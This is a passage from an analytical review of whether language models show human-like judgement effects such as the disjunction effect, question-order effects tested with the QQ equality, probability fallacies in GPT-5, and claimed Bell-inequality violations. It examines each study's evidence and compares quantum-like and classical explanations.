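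*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gives evidence that reasoning may do little to stop cues from influencing a model's choices. Twelve models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, in questions drawn from a set of about 140,000. A short cue before each question encouraged either indulgence or thrift. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after an indulgent cue. Turning reasoning on in four Qwen 3 models did not reliably reduce the cues' influence, and sometimes increased it.

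Responding to a cue can be sensible, as when someone who has just earned a reward buys a better jar of jam. Reasoning can't correct a taste the way it can correct an error in arithmetic, and it may produce more reasons for following the taste.

The two routes lead to different predictions, listed in the table. These predictions are inferred from the indirect evidence above, and no published experiment appears to have tested them on the disjunction effect.

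| Change to the test | If the model copies published findings | If the model fails to work through both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the original story and amounts with new ones | The effect shrinks | The effect remains |
| Turn reasoning on | The effect may remain | The effect shrinks |
| Ask the model to consider a win and a loss before choosing | The effect may remain | The effect disappears |
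| Add a report that people did not show the effect | The effect shrinks | Little changes |

The first row doesn't cover every kind of copying. A model could have learned a general habit from human writing, such as putting off decisions until the facts are known, and that habit would carry over to new stories.

### Expectations for the three tasks

A reasoning model is least likely to show the effect in the gamble, because a short calculation favours accepting in every condition. A conversational model, or a reasoning model with reasoning off, is more likely to show it. Even then, the model would have to tend to accept the bet when told the earlier result, whether a win or a loss, and tend to reject it when not told. None of these studies shows that combination.

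In the Prisoner's Dilemma, competing gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a reasoning model should again give the same answer in all three conditions unless it expects the opponent to decide as it does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers some indirect support from repeated games. Against an opponent that moved at random, a model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but chose the best move, competing, with 87% probability. Uncertainty about the opponent therefore did not generally make it cooperate. However, in early rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, the model sometimes misjudged the opponent, and its reasoning led it to cooperate too.

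A disjunction effect in a reasoning model seems most plausible in the holiday problem. The problem has no payoffs to average, and passing or failing an exam gives the kind of reason for a treat that changed choices in Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov's experiment. Every model there chose the expensive product more often after an indulgent cue than after a neutral sentence. But the neutral rate was much closer to the indulgent rate than to the thrifty one, so the absence of a special reason may lower purchases only slightly. A model, like a person, might also pay the $5 to wait simply because keeping an option open looks prudent.

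## Do question order and condition order change a model's answers?

Many language models answer differently when a prompt lists the same options in another order, and some answer differently when two questions are asked in the opposite order. Nobody appears to have measured whether a model's choice in a gamble depends on seeing the versions with a known outcome before or after the version with an unknown one. Quantum-like models make an exact prediction about question order, called the QQ equality, and people's answers in opinion polls mostly agree with it. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) appears to report the first test of this prediction on a language model. The model failed the test on 13 of 18 pairs of questions. But it was nearly certain of most of its answers, and swapping the answer labels changed several results, so the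 test is weak evidence about how the model reached its answers.

### Three kinds of order

Option order is the order of the answers within one question, such as "approve or disapprove" versus "disapprove or approve". Question order is the order in which two different questions are asked in one conversation. Condition order is the order in which the known and unknown versions of one decision problem are presented. A model could be sensitive to one of these and not to the others.

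Researchers have studied option order most. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) simulated survey responses with a version of Phi-3 that has about 3.5 billion parameters, and reversed the answer scale in half of them. This moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas such effects in human surveys are usually modest. Kang cites a study by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier that ran 334,800 simulated interviews with 18 models, almost all of which favoured options near the end of the list.

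Newer models seem less sensitive to how answer options are arranged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that listing an answer first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it, and that changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect. GPT-5-mini was an exception. It favored the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, but the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A correction for option order that works in one answer format may therefore make the bias worse in another.

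There is less evidence on question order. *CAPE* (2025) tested four older models on a personality questionnaire, with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo produced stable personality profiles, but the profiles from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were unstable, especially when the questions were grouped by trait.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared how language models judged companies' business models on several criteria, either separately or all at once. Many of the judgements differed significantly between the two methods. This shows that other questions in a prompt can affect an answer, but it doesn't show that their order does.

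Most researchers who simulate surveys avoid question-order effects by giving each question its own prompt. That may change, because putting several questions in one prompt is cheaper. *SCBO* (2026) proposes combining questions this way and treats the choice of order as a problem to solve, because a model can draw only on earlier answers when it writes each new one.

### An exact prediction about question order

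In September 1997, Gallup polled 1,002 Americans on whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. The share who said yes about Clinton was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, it was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

However, *Question order effects*, a survey about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, found no significant difference in answers between the two question orders.

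In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) looked at the combinations of answers behind the Gallup averages. The table covers people who answered yes or no to both questions, and its figures are rounded.

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
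| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Different answers to the two questions | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Asking about Gore before Clinton raised the share of people who trusted both men by about 7 percentage points and lowered the share who trusted neither by about 8. The share who trusted only one of them hardly changed. The QQ equality is the prediction that this last share is the same in either order. The difference between the two orders, usually written *q*, was −0.003.

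In a quantum-like model, answering a question moves the state vector onto the direction for that answer, and the probabilities for the second answer depend on that new state. Suppose the model has two dimensions and the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are 30° apart. After either answer about Clinton, the state is 30° from the same answer about Gore, so the chance of the opposite answer is 25%. The same holds if Gore comes first, so in either order 25% of people say yes to one and no to the other, whatever they believed at the start.

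The equality also holds when an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger region. Let *P* and *Q* stand for projecting the vector onto "yes" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Adding up the two ways of giving different answers, the terms that depend on the order cancel. The probability of different answers is then the average, for the person's state, of

*P* + *Q* − *PQ* − *QP*

Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves this expression unchanged. The derivation assumes that only answering the first question affects the person's state between the two questions.

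This prediction is more impressive than the fits to the disjunction effect, because it has no adjustable angle.

### How strong the human evidence is

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets and reported strong support for it. Seventy were national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two were laboratory experiments.

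More than half of the datasets come from two pairs of questions, so they are less varied than their number suggests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) reports that 26 of the surveys asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the country, and another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress.

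Order also made little difference in many of the surveys, and the equality is easy to satisfy when people answer much the same way in either order. Costello and Watts (2018) report in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that only 17 of the 72 datasets had an order effect above 0.1 on the measure Wang and colleagues used.

A test with few people can also miss a failure. Wang and Busemeyer found gaps of 7.6 and 4.3 points between the two orders in their two laboratory experiments. Neither gap was statistically significant, but only about 110 people answered in each order. The Gallup polls are better evidence. The gap was only 0.3 points in both the Clinton and Gore poll and a similar one about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, even though order changed the answers noticeably.

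The equality clearly failed in one Gallup poll, which Wang and Busemeyer analysed separately. Gallup asked people whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. People answered the two questions differently 34% of the time when the Rose question came first and 19% when the Jackson question did. Wang and Busemeyer say their model should fail here because the interviewer described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, which changed people's state between the questions.

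*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could treat each description as part of the question that follows it. That would leave two longer questions with nothing between them, so the equality should hold. The objection has some force, because every survey question contains some information. Unless researchers decide in advance how much information is too much, they can blame any failure of the equality on the information given.

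### Stricter tests of the simple models

The simplest quantum-like models give each answer a single direction, as in the example with the 30° angle. They predict much more than the QQ equality. A person who says yes to the first question should say yes to the second with the same probability in either order, and a person who says no to the first should say no to the second with that probability too. The Clinton and Gore poll gives four very different rates:

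| First answer | Same answer to the second question |
|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 92% |
| No to Clinton | 62% |
| Yes to Gore | 74% |
| No to Gore | 89% |

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested this requirement on all 72 datasets, and 65 failed it, so the simple models are wrong for those 65. The other seven showed no order effect, so a classical model could explain them just as well.

Another limit is that a simple quantum-like model can't fit the answers to a poll about national service, as *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) shows. Ipsos asked 2,158 British adults leading questions from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. Support for bringing back national service was 45% after questions about unemployment and teenage crime, and 34% after questions about war and weapons. In a simple quantum-like model, the most popular answer to one question can't have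 a larger share than the most popular answer to the question before it. But in the poll, 52% of people said they were worried about youth unemployment, and 81% then said they were worried about teenage crime.

Models that give each answer a larger region avoid both problems. They must still satisfy the QQ equality but have few other constraints, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call for more work on how to test them.

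Standard quantum models also can't account for order effects and people repeating their earlier answers at the same time. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues raised this problem in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), before Tull and Ozawa did. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), Busemeyer and Wang asked 325 participants one question, then another, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues. They reported that the results supported the quantum prediction that the answer to the repeated question becomes uncertain. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) notes that some participants change their answer and others repeat it, and uses a more general kind of quantum model to allow for both.

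General quantum models can satisfy the QQ equality but don't have to, so a researcher who adopts one to explain repeated answers loses the exact prediction that made the standard model attractive.

### How a classical process satisfies the equality

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models don't generally satisfy the QQ equality. Some do, however, and Kang proves it for a very simple one. Suppose that a person repeats their first answer with a fixed probability *r*, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let *u* and *v* be the "yes" rates of the two questions when each comes first. People give different answers only if they don't repeat themselves, so in either order the probability of different answers is:

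(1 − *r*) × [*u* × (1 − *v*) + (1 − *u*) × *v*]

For example, suppose two questions get yes rates of 50% and 70% when asked first, and people repeat their first answer on the second question 20% of the time. The share who give different answers is 0.8 × 50% = 40% in both orders. The 50% rate rises to 54% when its question comes second, and the 70% rate falls to 66%. This non-quantum process moves the two rates closer together, as happened with Clinton's and Gore's.

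The same kind of process can also fail the test if people repeat one answer more often than the other. If they repeat a yes 30% of the time and a no 10% of the time, the shares in this example are 42% and 38%, so the equality fails.

Neither passing nor failing the test therefore identifies the process behind the answers. Passing is compatible with both a quantum-like process and simple repetition, while failing rules out the standard quantum-like model but not more general ones. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* points out that classical models with no order effect satisfy the equality automatically. It regards the equality as suggestive of a standard quantum model when order effects are also present, because the combination is a real constraint.

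Simple repetition doesn't explain the human data well. It implies that order should matter most when the two questions have very different "yes" rates. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested this for a model of that type and found almost no correlation in people (0.04).

Costello and Watts propose a better classical explanation. In their model, people judge how likely a statement is by drawing examples from memory, with some random error, and examples drawn for the first question are more likely to be drawn again for the second. The model satisfies the QQ equality and, unlike the quantum-like model, predicts the direction of the order effect in advance. If a yes to one question makes a yes to the other more likely, asking that question first should raise the other's "yes" rate. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.41 across the 72 datasets and at 0.71 across the 17 with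 the largest effects. Some of this correlation may be an artifact, because the predicted and actual effects are calculated partly from the same answers.

### Kang's test of a language model

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode off. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, including the one about Clinton and Gore. Three more repeated old pairs with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised the originals. The last five were new, including a pair about whether to interview each of two job applicants, one with an employment gap and one who had changed jobs often.

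The method doesn't rely on sampling many replies. Kang asked the first question and read the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. He then made two copies of the conversation, one with each answer filled in as the model's own, and read the probabilities for the second question in both. Suppose that the model says yes to the first question with probability 70%. If it would then say no to the second 20% of the time after a yes, and yes 40% of the time after a no, the probability of different answers is:

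0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%

Repeating the procedure with the questions reversed gives the other share. Because the method fills in both possible answers to the first question, it measures how the model would answer the second question even after a first answer it would almost never give.

The model answered the 13 pairs from old surveys, and their renamed versions, with the letter A or B. Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping which letter stood for which answer, and averaged the results. A pair passed if the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other.

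Question order had large effects for most of the 18 question pairs. For 12 pairs, the changes in the two questions' "yes" rates added up to about 50 percentage points or more, compared with about 15 points for people in the Clinton and Gore poll. For four other pairs, the model's total was under 3 points.

Thirteen pairs failed the QQ test and five passed. Kang also ran eight of the pairs with an instruction to answer as an average American survey respondent would have in the year of the original survey, and six failed. In one pair, *q* went from −0.01 under the ordinary instruction to −1.00, the most extreme value possible, because the model gave the same answer to both questions in one order and different answers in the other.

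The check for whether the model was recalling the surveys was inconclusive because it included only three comparisons. Changing the names made little difference to the total order effect for Clinton and Gore, but reduced it from 98 points to zero for a pair from 1995.

### Saturation and labels

Kang counts a pair as saturated if the model gives one answer more than 99% of the probability in over half of the measurements. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Even with the instruction to imitate a survey respondent, seven of the eight pairs were saturated.

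Saturation makes the QQ test very crude. If a model is certain of every answer, its two answers under a given set of labels either always differ or never do, so *q* can only be −1, 0 or 1. A tiny change in the model's preference could turn a perfect pass (0) into the worst possible failure (−1 or 1), whereas in a human survey it would change the result by a fraction of a point.

One pair passed even though question order changed both "yes" rates by 39 points. With question A first, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. With question B first, it always said no to both. The pair passed because the model's two answers never differed in either order. A model that always copied its first answer would produce the same pattern, so a pass can mean little.

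The standard quantum-like model could not produce this pattern. If the two answers always match, projecting the state vector onto "yes" to A must give the same result as projecting it onto "yes" to B. The two questions must then have the same "yes" rate when each comes first, but the rates here were 39% and 0%. Kang does not make this calculation, but he warns that passing the test doesn't show that a quantum model can reproduce all the answers.

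The labels also had a large effect. Four pairs failed with one assignment of letters and passed with the other. The table lists these four and the Clinton and Gore pair, which failed with both assignments.

| Question pair | *q* with the first labels | *q* with the labels swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Brown | +0.36 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| An approve-or-disapprove pair | −0.62 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
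| Another approve-or-disapprove pair | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Criticism in the 2008 survey | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Clinton and Gore | −0.56 | +0.92 | +0.18 |

The Clinton and Gore pair has the same average as the Blair and Brown pair, but for different reasons. The Clinton and Gore average combines two large failures in opposite directions, which partly cancel, while the Blair and Brown average combines a moderate failure with a pass.

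These failures occur because a single-letter answer carries too little information for this test when the model is nearly certain. They don't seem to come from a technical fault. The two permitted answers received almost all of the model's probability, and in spot checks the measured probabilities agreed with 200 sampled pairs of answers per order.

### Contextuality

Some researchers look for a stronger sign of quantum-like behaviour, called contextuality. The definition in Kang's study starts from the fact that order can directly change the answer to each question. Suppose that reversing the order changes the answer to question A for at least 5% of people and the answer to question B for at least 10%. The share who give different answers to the two questions could then change by up to 15 points for that reason alone. A pair counts as contextual only if the share changes by more than the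 two order effects added together:

size of *q* > order effect for A + order effect for B

None of the pairs met this standard under either instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, 16 of the 18 pairs were definitely not contextual and two were too close to the limit to classify. Under the survey-respondent instruction, five were definitely not contextual and three were too close to classify.

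Any pair that satisfies the QQ equality exactly has a *q* of zero and so can't be contextual in this sense. So the human surveys that best fit the quantum-like prediction aren't evidence of contextuality. Even the baseball poll isn't contextual, because its *q* of 0.15 is smaller than its combined order effects of 0.25.

### Whether larger models would do better

Kang tested one small model, so the results may not apply to larger ones. But larger models can be saturated too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models gave the same answer in all 33 attempts for 82.7% of question-model pairs.

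Letting the model write a full answer might give different results. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a model's most probable first token often doesn't match the answer it gives when it can reply freely. Nobody appears to have run the QQ test on full answers or on a model that reasons before answering.

Another way to create variety is to ask the model to play many different people. Kang proves that if each simulated person satisfies the equality, the whole group does too, as long as the same mixture of people answers in each order. But a group can also satisfy the equality when none of its members do, for example if half have a *q* of +0.3 and the other half −0.3. This is another reason to look at each simulated person separately.

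### The order of the known and unknown versions

In people, condition order can determine whether the disjunction effect appears, as Broekaert and colleagues found with the gamble. The closest evidence for language models is that earlier questions and answers can change later answers. This makes an effect of condition order likely but doesn't show its direction. A model that tends to repeat its earlier answers would accept the gamble more often in the unknown condition after accepting it in the known ones, which would hide a disjunction effect.

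The QQ equality is not a suitable test here, because a version of the gamble that begins "you have won $200" gives the language model new information just before it answers, much as the baseball poll did for its respondents. If the equality failed, a supporter of quantum-like models could reasonably say that those models don't predict it in this case.

Filling in the model's answers, as Kang did, would be more useful. An experimenter could measure how often a model accepts the unknown version on its own, after a known version with "accept" filled in, and after the same known version with "refuse" filled in. If the rates after "accept" and "refuse" differ, the earlier answer is influencing the model's choice. If those two rates match but differ from the rate for the unknown version alone, the text of the earlier question is the more likely cause.

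## Claims that quantum models fit language model answers

Two groups of researchers claim that quantum models describe language models' answers. One group found that GPT-5's mistakes about probability resemble those that an early quantum-like model allows. The other found that ChatGPT and Gemini combine words in a way that exceeds a classical limit. Both results have simpler explanations, and neither group compared a quantum-like model of judgement with a classical one on the same answers. Neither group asked a language model to make a choice while an outcome was unknown, so their results don't show whether language models have a disjunction effect.

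### GPT-5 and the election questions

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused a task that Huang and colleagues had given to Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants judged how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, alone and in combinations such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, gave it that person's age, gender, education and home state, and told it to answer as if the result were not yet known. Each run produced 78 judgements.

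The study looked for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone, and the disjunction fallacy, which is judging "A or B" less probable than A alone or B alone. A fallacy is double if the combined judgement is wrong compared with both A and B. The study also tested complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive cases must total 100%.

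| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgements with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the total for the two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error in the total for the four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
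| Correlation between the two kinds of fallacy | 0.03 | 0.97 |

GPT-5's low fallacy rates don't seem to come from information about who won the election. The rates fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%, when the researchers asked 100 of the simulated people about unnamed candidates in 2028.

### The early quantum-like model

Busemeyer, Pothos and two colleagues proposed the early model in 2011 to explain people's answers to questions like the one about Linda, a character invented by Tversky and Kahneman. Linda was a politically active student, and most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the model, people consider the more likely description first. Suppose the state vector is 20° from "feminist" and 75° from "bank teller", and those two directions are 55° apart. The probability of "bank teller" is then 7%. The probability of "feminist" is 88%, and after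 a person answers yes to that, the probability of "bank teller" is 33%, so the probability of "feminist bank teller" is 0.88 × 0.33, or 29%.

In these models, interference produces both the conjunction fallacy and the disjunction effect. The probabilities for a feminist bank teller (29%) and a bank teller who is not a feminist (8%) add up to 37%, and a negative interference term of 30 points reduces this to the 7% given when "bank teller" is judged directly.

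The early model allows single fallacies but not double ones, because the 29% can't exceed the 88% it was calculated from. Huang and colleagues later added noise to the model so that it could produce the double fallacies and complementarity errors that people make. GPT-5 made almost none of these, so Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that it resembles the early model more than the later one. They also argue that the early model implies a correlation between the two kinds of fallacy, though they accept that GPT-5's correlation may result from its low fallacy rates.

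### Simpler explanations of GPT-5's answers

This conclusion comes from comparing general patterns. Imannezhad and colleagues describe two classical models, one with random noise and one based on sampling, but did not fit these or any quantum-like model to GPT-5's answers.

The early model also fits less well than it seems. For each pair of states, it first considers the most probable single result, such as Trump winning Missouri, in both combinations that contain it, so the probabilities of those two combinations add up to the probability of that result. The other two combinations contain the opposite result, a Biden win in Missouri. If GPT-5 judges either of them more probable than a Biden win in Missouri alone, the four combinations must total more than 100% under this model. In the Linda example they total 130%. GPT-5's totals were almost exactly 100%, so under this model, fallacies about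 the least probable result must have been very rare or very small. Imannezhad and colleagues do not make this calculation.

The correlation of 0.97 doesn't need a quantum explanation either. Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 9% chance of winning Missouri but a 10% chance of winning both Missouri and Michigan. If it otherwise follows ordinary logic, it must give Trump a 91% chance of winning Missouri but only a 90% chance of winning at least one of the two states. Each conjunction fallacy then produces a disjunction fallacy of the same size, whatever caused the conjunction fallacy. The two sets of states also had very different fallacy rates, and combining them would raise the correlation further.

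A memory limit may explain why GPT-5 was so consistent in some ways and not in others. To imitate human memory, the researchers included only its previous seven questions and answers with each new question. The questions about the six single results came first, so GPT-5 could often subtract one candidate's chance from 100 to get the other's. For 65 of the 72 remaining questions, none of those six answers were included.

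Small errors would then be enough to produce single fallacies. On average, GPT-5 gave Biden about a 9% chance of winning Missouri and a 70% chance of winning Michigan. If Biden won Missouri, he would almost certainly win Michigan too, so his chance of winning both should also be close to 9%. An answer of 10% for both states would be a single fallacy, but a double fallacy would require an answer above 70%. Nobody has tested this explanation, but asking every question in a separate conversation would be a simple first test.

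A classical model that adds independent noise to every answer wouldn't fit either, because the two candidates' chances often wouldn't add up to 100%. To fit, a classical model would have to allow for GPT-5 calculating some answers from others.

Even if GPT-5's beliefs were quantum-like, its choices would not necessarily show the disjunction effect. Suppose a model prefers to accept a bet both after a win and after a loss, and weighs both cases when it doesn't know the result. It will then still prefer to accept, whatever weights it uses, even if they don't add up to 100%. Incoherent probabilities can reverse the choice only if the model also ignores one or both outcomes, or values them differently when it is uncertain.

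### Classical accounts of earlier models

Researchers had already used classical models to explain incoherent answers from language models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as:

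P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*)

The sums differed from zero in the same way as people's do. Sums with more plus terms than minus terms were above zero, while those with equal numbers of each were close to zero. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

The Bayesian sampler, a classical model, can produce this pattern. It assumes people estimate a probability from a few imagined cases and then pull the estimate towards 50%. Suppose each judgement is on average 0.8 times the true belief plus 10 points. Beliefs of 30%, 20% and 50% for the three terms above are coherent, but they become judgements of 34%, 26% and 50%, so the sum is 10 points instead of zero.

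The sampler can also produce the conjunction fallacy if people imagine fewer cases for combined events, because the pull towards 50% is then stronger. For example, if the judgement of a combined event is 0.6 times the belief plus 20 points, a belief of 8% becomes a judgement of about 25%. A belief of 10% about one of its parts, which is pulled less strongly, becomes only 18%.

Zhu and Griffiths found that a model with random noise explained the general pattern as well as the sampler did. They preferred the sampler because training a language model to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference. They did not test a quantum-like model. Their results are too old to indicate what current language models can do, but they show that incoherent answers alone are not evidence of quantum-like reasoning.

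### Human evidence against the quantum account

The early quantum-like model has also fit some human data poorly. It attributes the conjunction fallacy to the order in which people consider two descriptions, so asking about them one at a time should produce an order effect. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2018) reports seven tests of this prediction, each with 302 to 496 French students. The tests used the Linda story and three others known to cause the fallacy.

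The simplest models, which give each answer a single direction, failed all seven tests. More general models failed at least three. In two of these, question order changed the share of "yes" answers by less than 10 percentage points, which the researchers treated as no meaningful effect. The QQ equality requires the share of people who answer the two questions differently to be the same in both orders. In one of the Linda tests, students did so 55% of the time when "bank teller" came first and 35% when "feminist" came first.

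Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that, in the quantum models, judging "feminist bank teller" silently and answering two questions aloud are the same process. This is their answer to a defender of the models who could object that the two differ. Their limit of 10 points is a matter of judgement, and a smaller order effect could still exist.

GPT-5's task included each combination in both orders, but Imannezhad and colleagues do not report whether order changed the answers. Comparing the answers between the two orders would test the early model better than the correlation between fallacies does.

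### Animals and sounds

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, based on a test adapted from physics. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose a good example of the phrase "the animal acts", where the act is making a sound. Each question combined one pair of animals (horse and bear, or tiger and cat) with one pair of sounds (growls and whinnies, or snorts and meows). For example, one question offered "the horse growls", "the bear whinnies", "the horse whinnies" and "the bear growls".

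Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and bear, cat, whinnies and meows count as −1. Each answer's score is the value of the chosen animal multiplied by the value of the chosen sound. The test adds the average scores from three of the questions and subtracts the average from the question about horses, bears, growls and whinnies.

Suppose a person always makes the same pick from each pair, whatever the other pair is. If their two picks of sounds have the same value, the scores for horse and bear cancel and those for tiger and cat add up to 2 or −2. If the picks have opposite values, the reverse happens. Each person's total is therefore 2 or −2, so the average over people cannot be above 2. This limit is a version of Bell's inequality, which physicists use to test whether particles carry fixed properties. Quantum theory allows values up to about 2.83, and the arithmetic maximum is 4.

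Earlier, 81 people had scored 2.42 on this test. The language models scored between 2.12 and 4:

| Method | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Guided conversation | 4 | 4 |
| 81 answers, with a prompt encouraging imagination | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| 81 answers, with a neutral prompt | 3.09 | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues conclude that the code language models learn is "structurally quantum and not classical". But anyone can score 4 by giving four sensible answers: the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls and the cat meows. A computer program could do the same by storing those four answers.

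The scores exceed 2 because the choice of animal changes with the sounds offered. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger 78% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 4% of the time when they were snorts and meows, because tigers growl and cats meow. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) cites other violations of Bell's inequality by language models interpreting text. Those results should also be checked for whether each answer depends directly on the other question.

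### The criticism and the reply

Sienicki (2026) argues that this is not a real Bell test, because the model sees both pairs of words in the same prompt. A proper version would use two isolated copies of the model, show one the animals and the other the sounds, and choose the pairs at random. Two such copies on ordinary computers could not average a score above 2 in the long run, even if they shared a list of random numbers beforehand. A score above 2 in the original test therefore depends on letting the model see both pairs, and can't show that its code is quantum.

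Sienicki also points out that 4 is above the quantum limit of 2.83. If the scores measured quantum structure in the usual sense, quantum theory could not explain the highest ones. Aerts and colleagues average the results from their two prompts, getting 2.67 for ChatGPT and 3.06 for Gemini, and call these averages consistent with the human results. But the prompts asked for different things, and Gemini's average is still above the quantum limit.

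Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), who helped write the paper, have replied to the criticism. They accept that the experiments were exploratory and that future ones should use independent sessions and random orders. They also agree that a model's use of vectors does not make it quantum.

They maintain that their result holds despite the changing picks. They think entanglement, the quantum link between particles that violates Bell's inequality, can also mean a connection of meaning between words. They add that some physics experiments have also found that results on one side vary with the measurement on the other. Those findings may be a reason for caution about idealised tests, but ChatGPT's picks changed by 74 percentage points, far too much to treat as an imperfection.

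Sienicki had raised a related objection in an unpublished manuscript, using the approach to contextuality that Kang applied to question order. Under this approach, a result is contextual only if some of the excess over the limit remains after subtracting the direct changes in the picks. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT exceeded the limit by 1.09, but the direct changes add up to about 4.9 on the same scale. People exceeded it by 0.42 and their direct changes add up to about 3.8, so neither result is contextual by this standard.

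Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini consider this standard useful but not decisive for entanglement in their broader sense. They can use the word this way, but a stored list of four answers would then count as entangled too, so calling a result entangled would describe it without providing evidence against a classical process.

Aerts and colleagues also claim to find quantum statistics in stories. They ranked the words in a story by how often they appeared, treated each word's rank as its energy, and fitted a quantum formula that physicists use for certain particles. In a Winnie-the-Pooh story by Gemini, "the" appeared 98 times. The quantum formula gave 103, and a classical formula gave 23.

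Sienicki objects that the classical formula is a weak competitor because it falls too slowly at first to match any ordinary text. The quantum formula, by contrast, can closely resemble Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. An earlier comment by Sienicki and Sienicki adds that shuffling a story's words would leave the fit unchanged. Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini agree that the fit alone therefore can't show that a text has meaning, but still regard it as part of a larger case.

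The animal test changes the options, whereas a disjunction test keeps them the same and changes what the chooser knows, so these results don't predict what a model would do with an unknown outcome. They do show why a disjunction test must offer the same options in all three conditions, since ChatGPT's picks depended strongly on the alternatives.

### Khrennikov's gap between people and machines

In *Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition*, Khrennikov (2026) argues that human thought depends on context in ways that classical probability describes poorly, citing order effects and the disjunction effect as examples. Unlike Aerts and colleagues, who see a similarity between human thought and AI, he thinks current AI remains largely detached from this kind of thinking. He suggests building quantum-like models into AI systems so that robots and avatars behave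 more like people.

The paper is conceptual and contains no tests of language models. Existing tests don't support such a simple division. GPT-5 made fewer probability errors than people, which fits the idea of a gap between the two. But language models also respond to context, sometimes differently from people. Kang's small model showed larger order effects than people typically do, and ChatGPT's choice of animal depended heavily on context.

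Khrennikov also proposes running quantum-like AI on ordinary computers. If that works, classical machines could show quantum-like behaviour too, so it can't be a basic difference between human and machine intelligence. It would instead be a difference in how current systems behave, which experiments can measure.

The disjunction effect would be a good test for such a difference. If people showed a reliable negative interference term and language models showed none on the same questions, that would support Khrennikov's claim that the two behave differently. It would not show that the human process was quantum-like, because classical models can produce the same rates.
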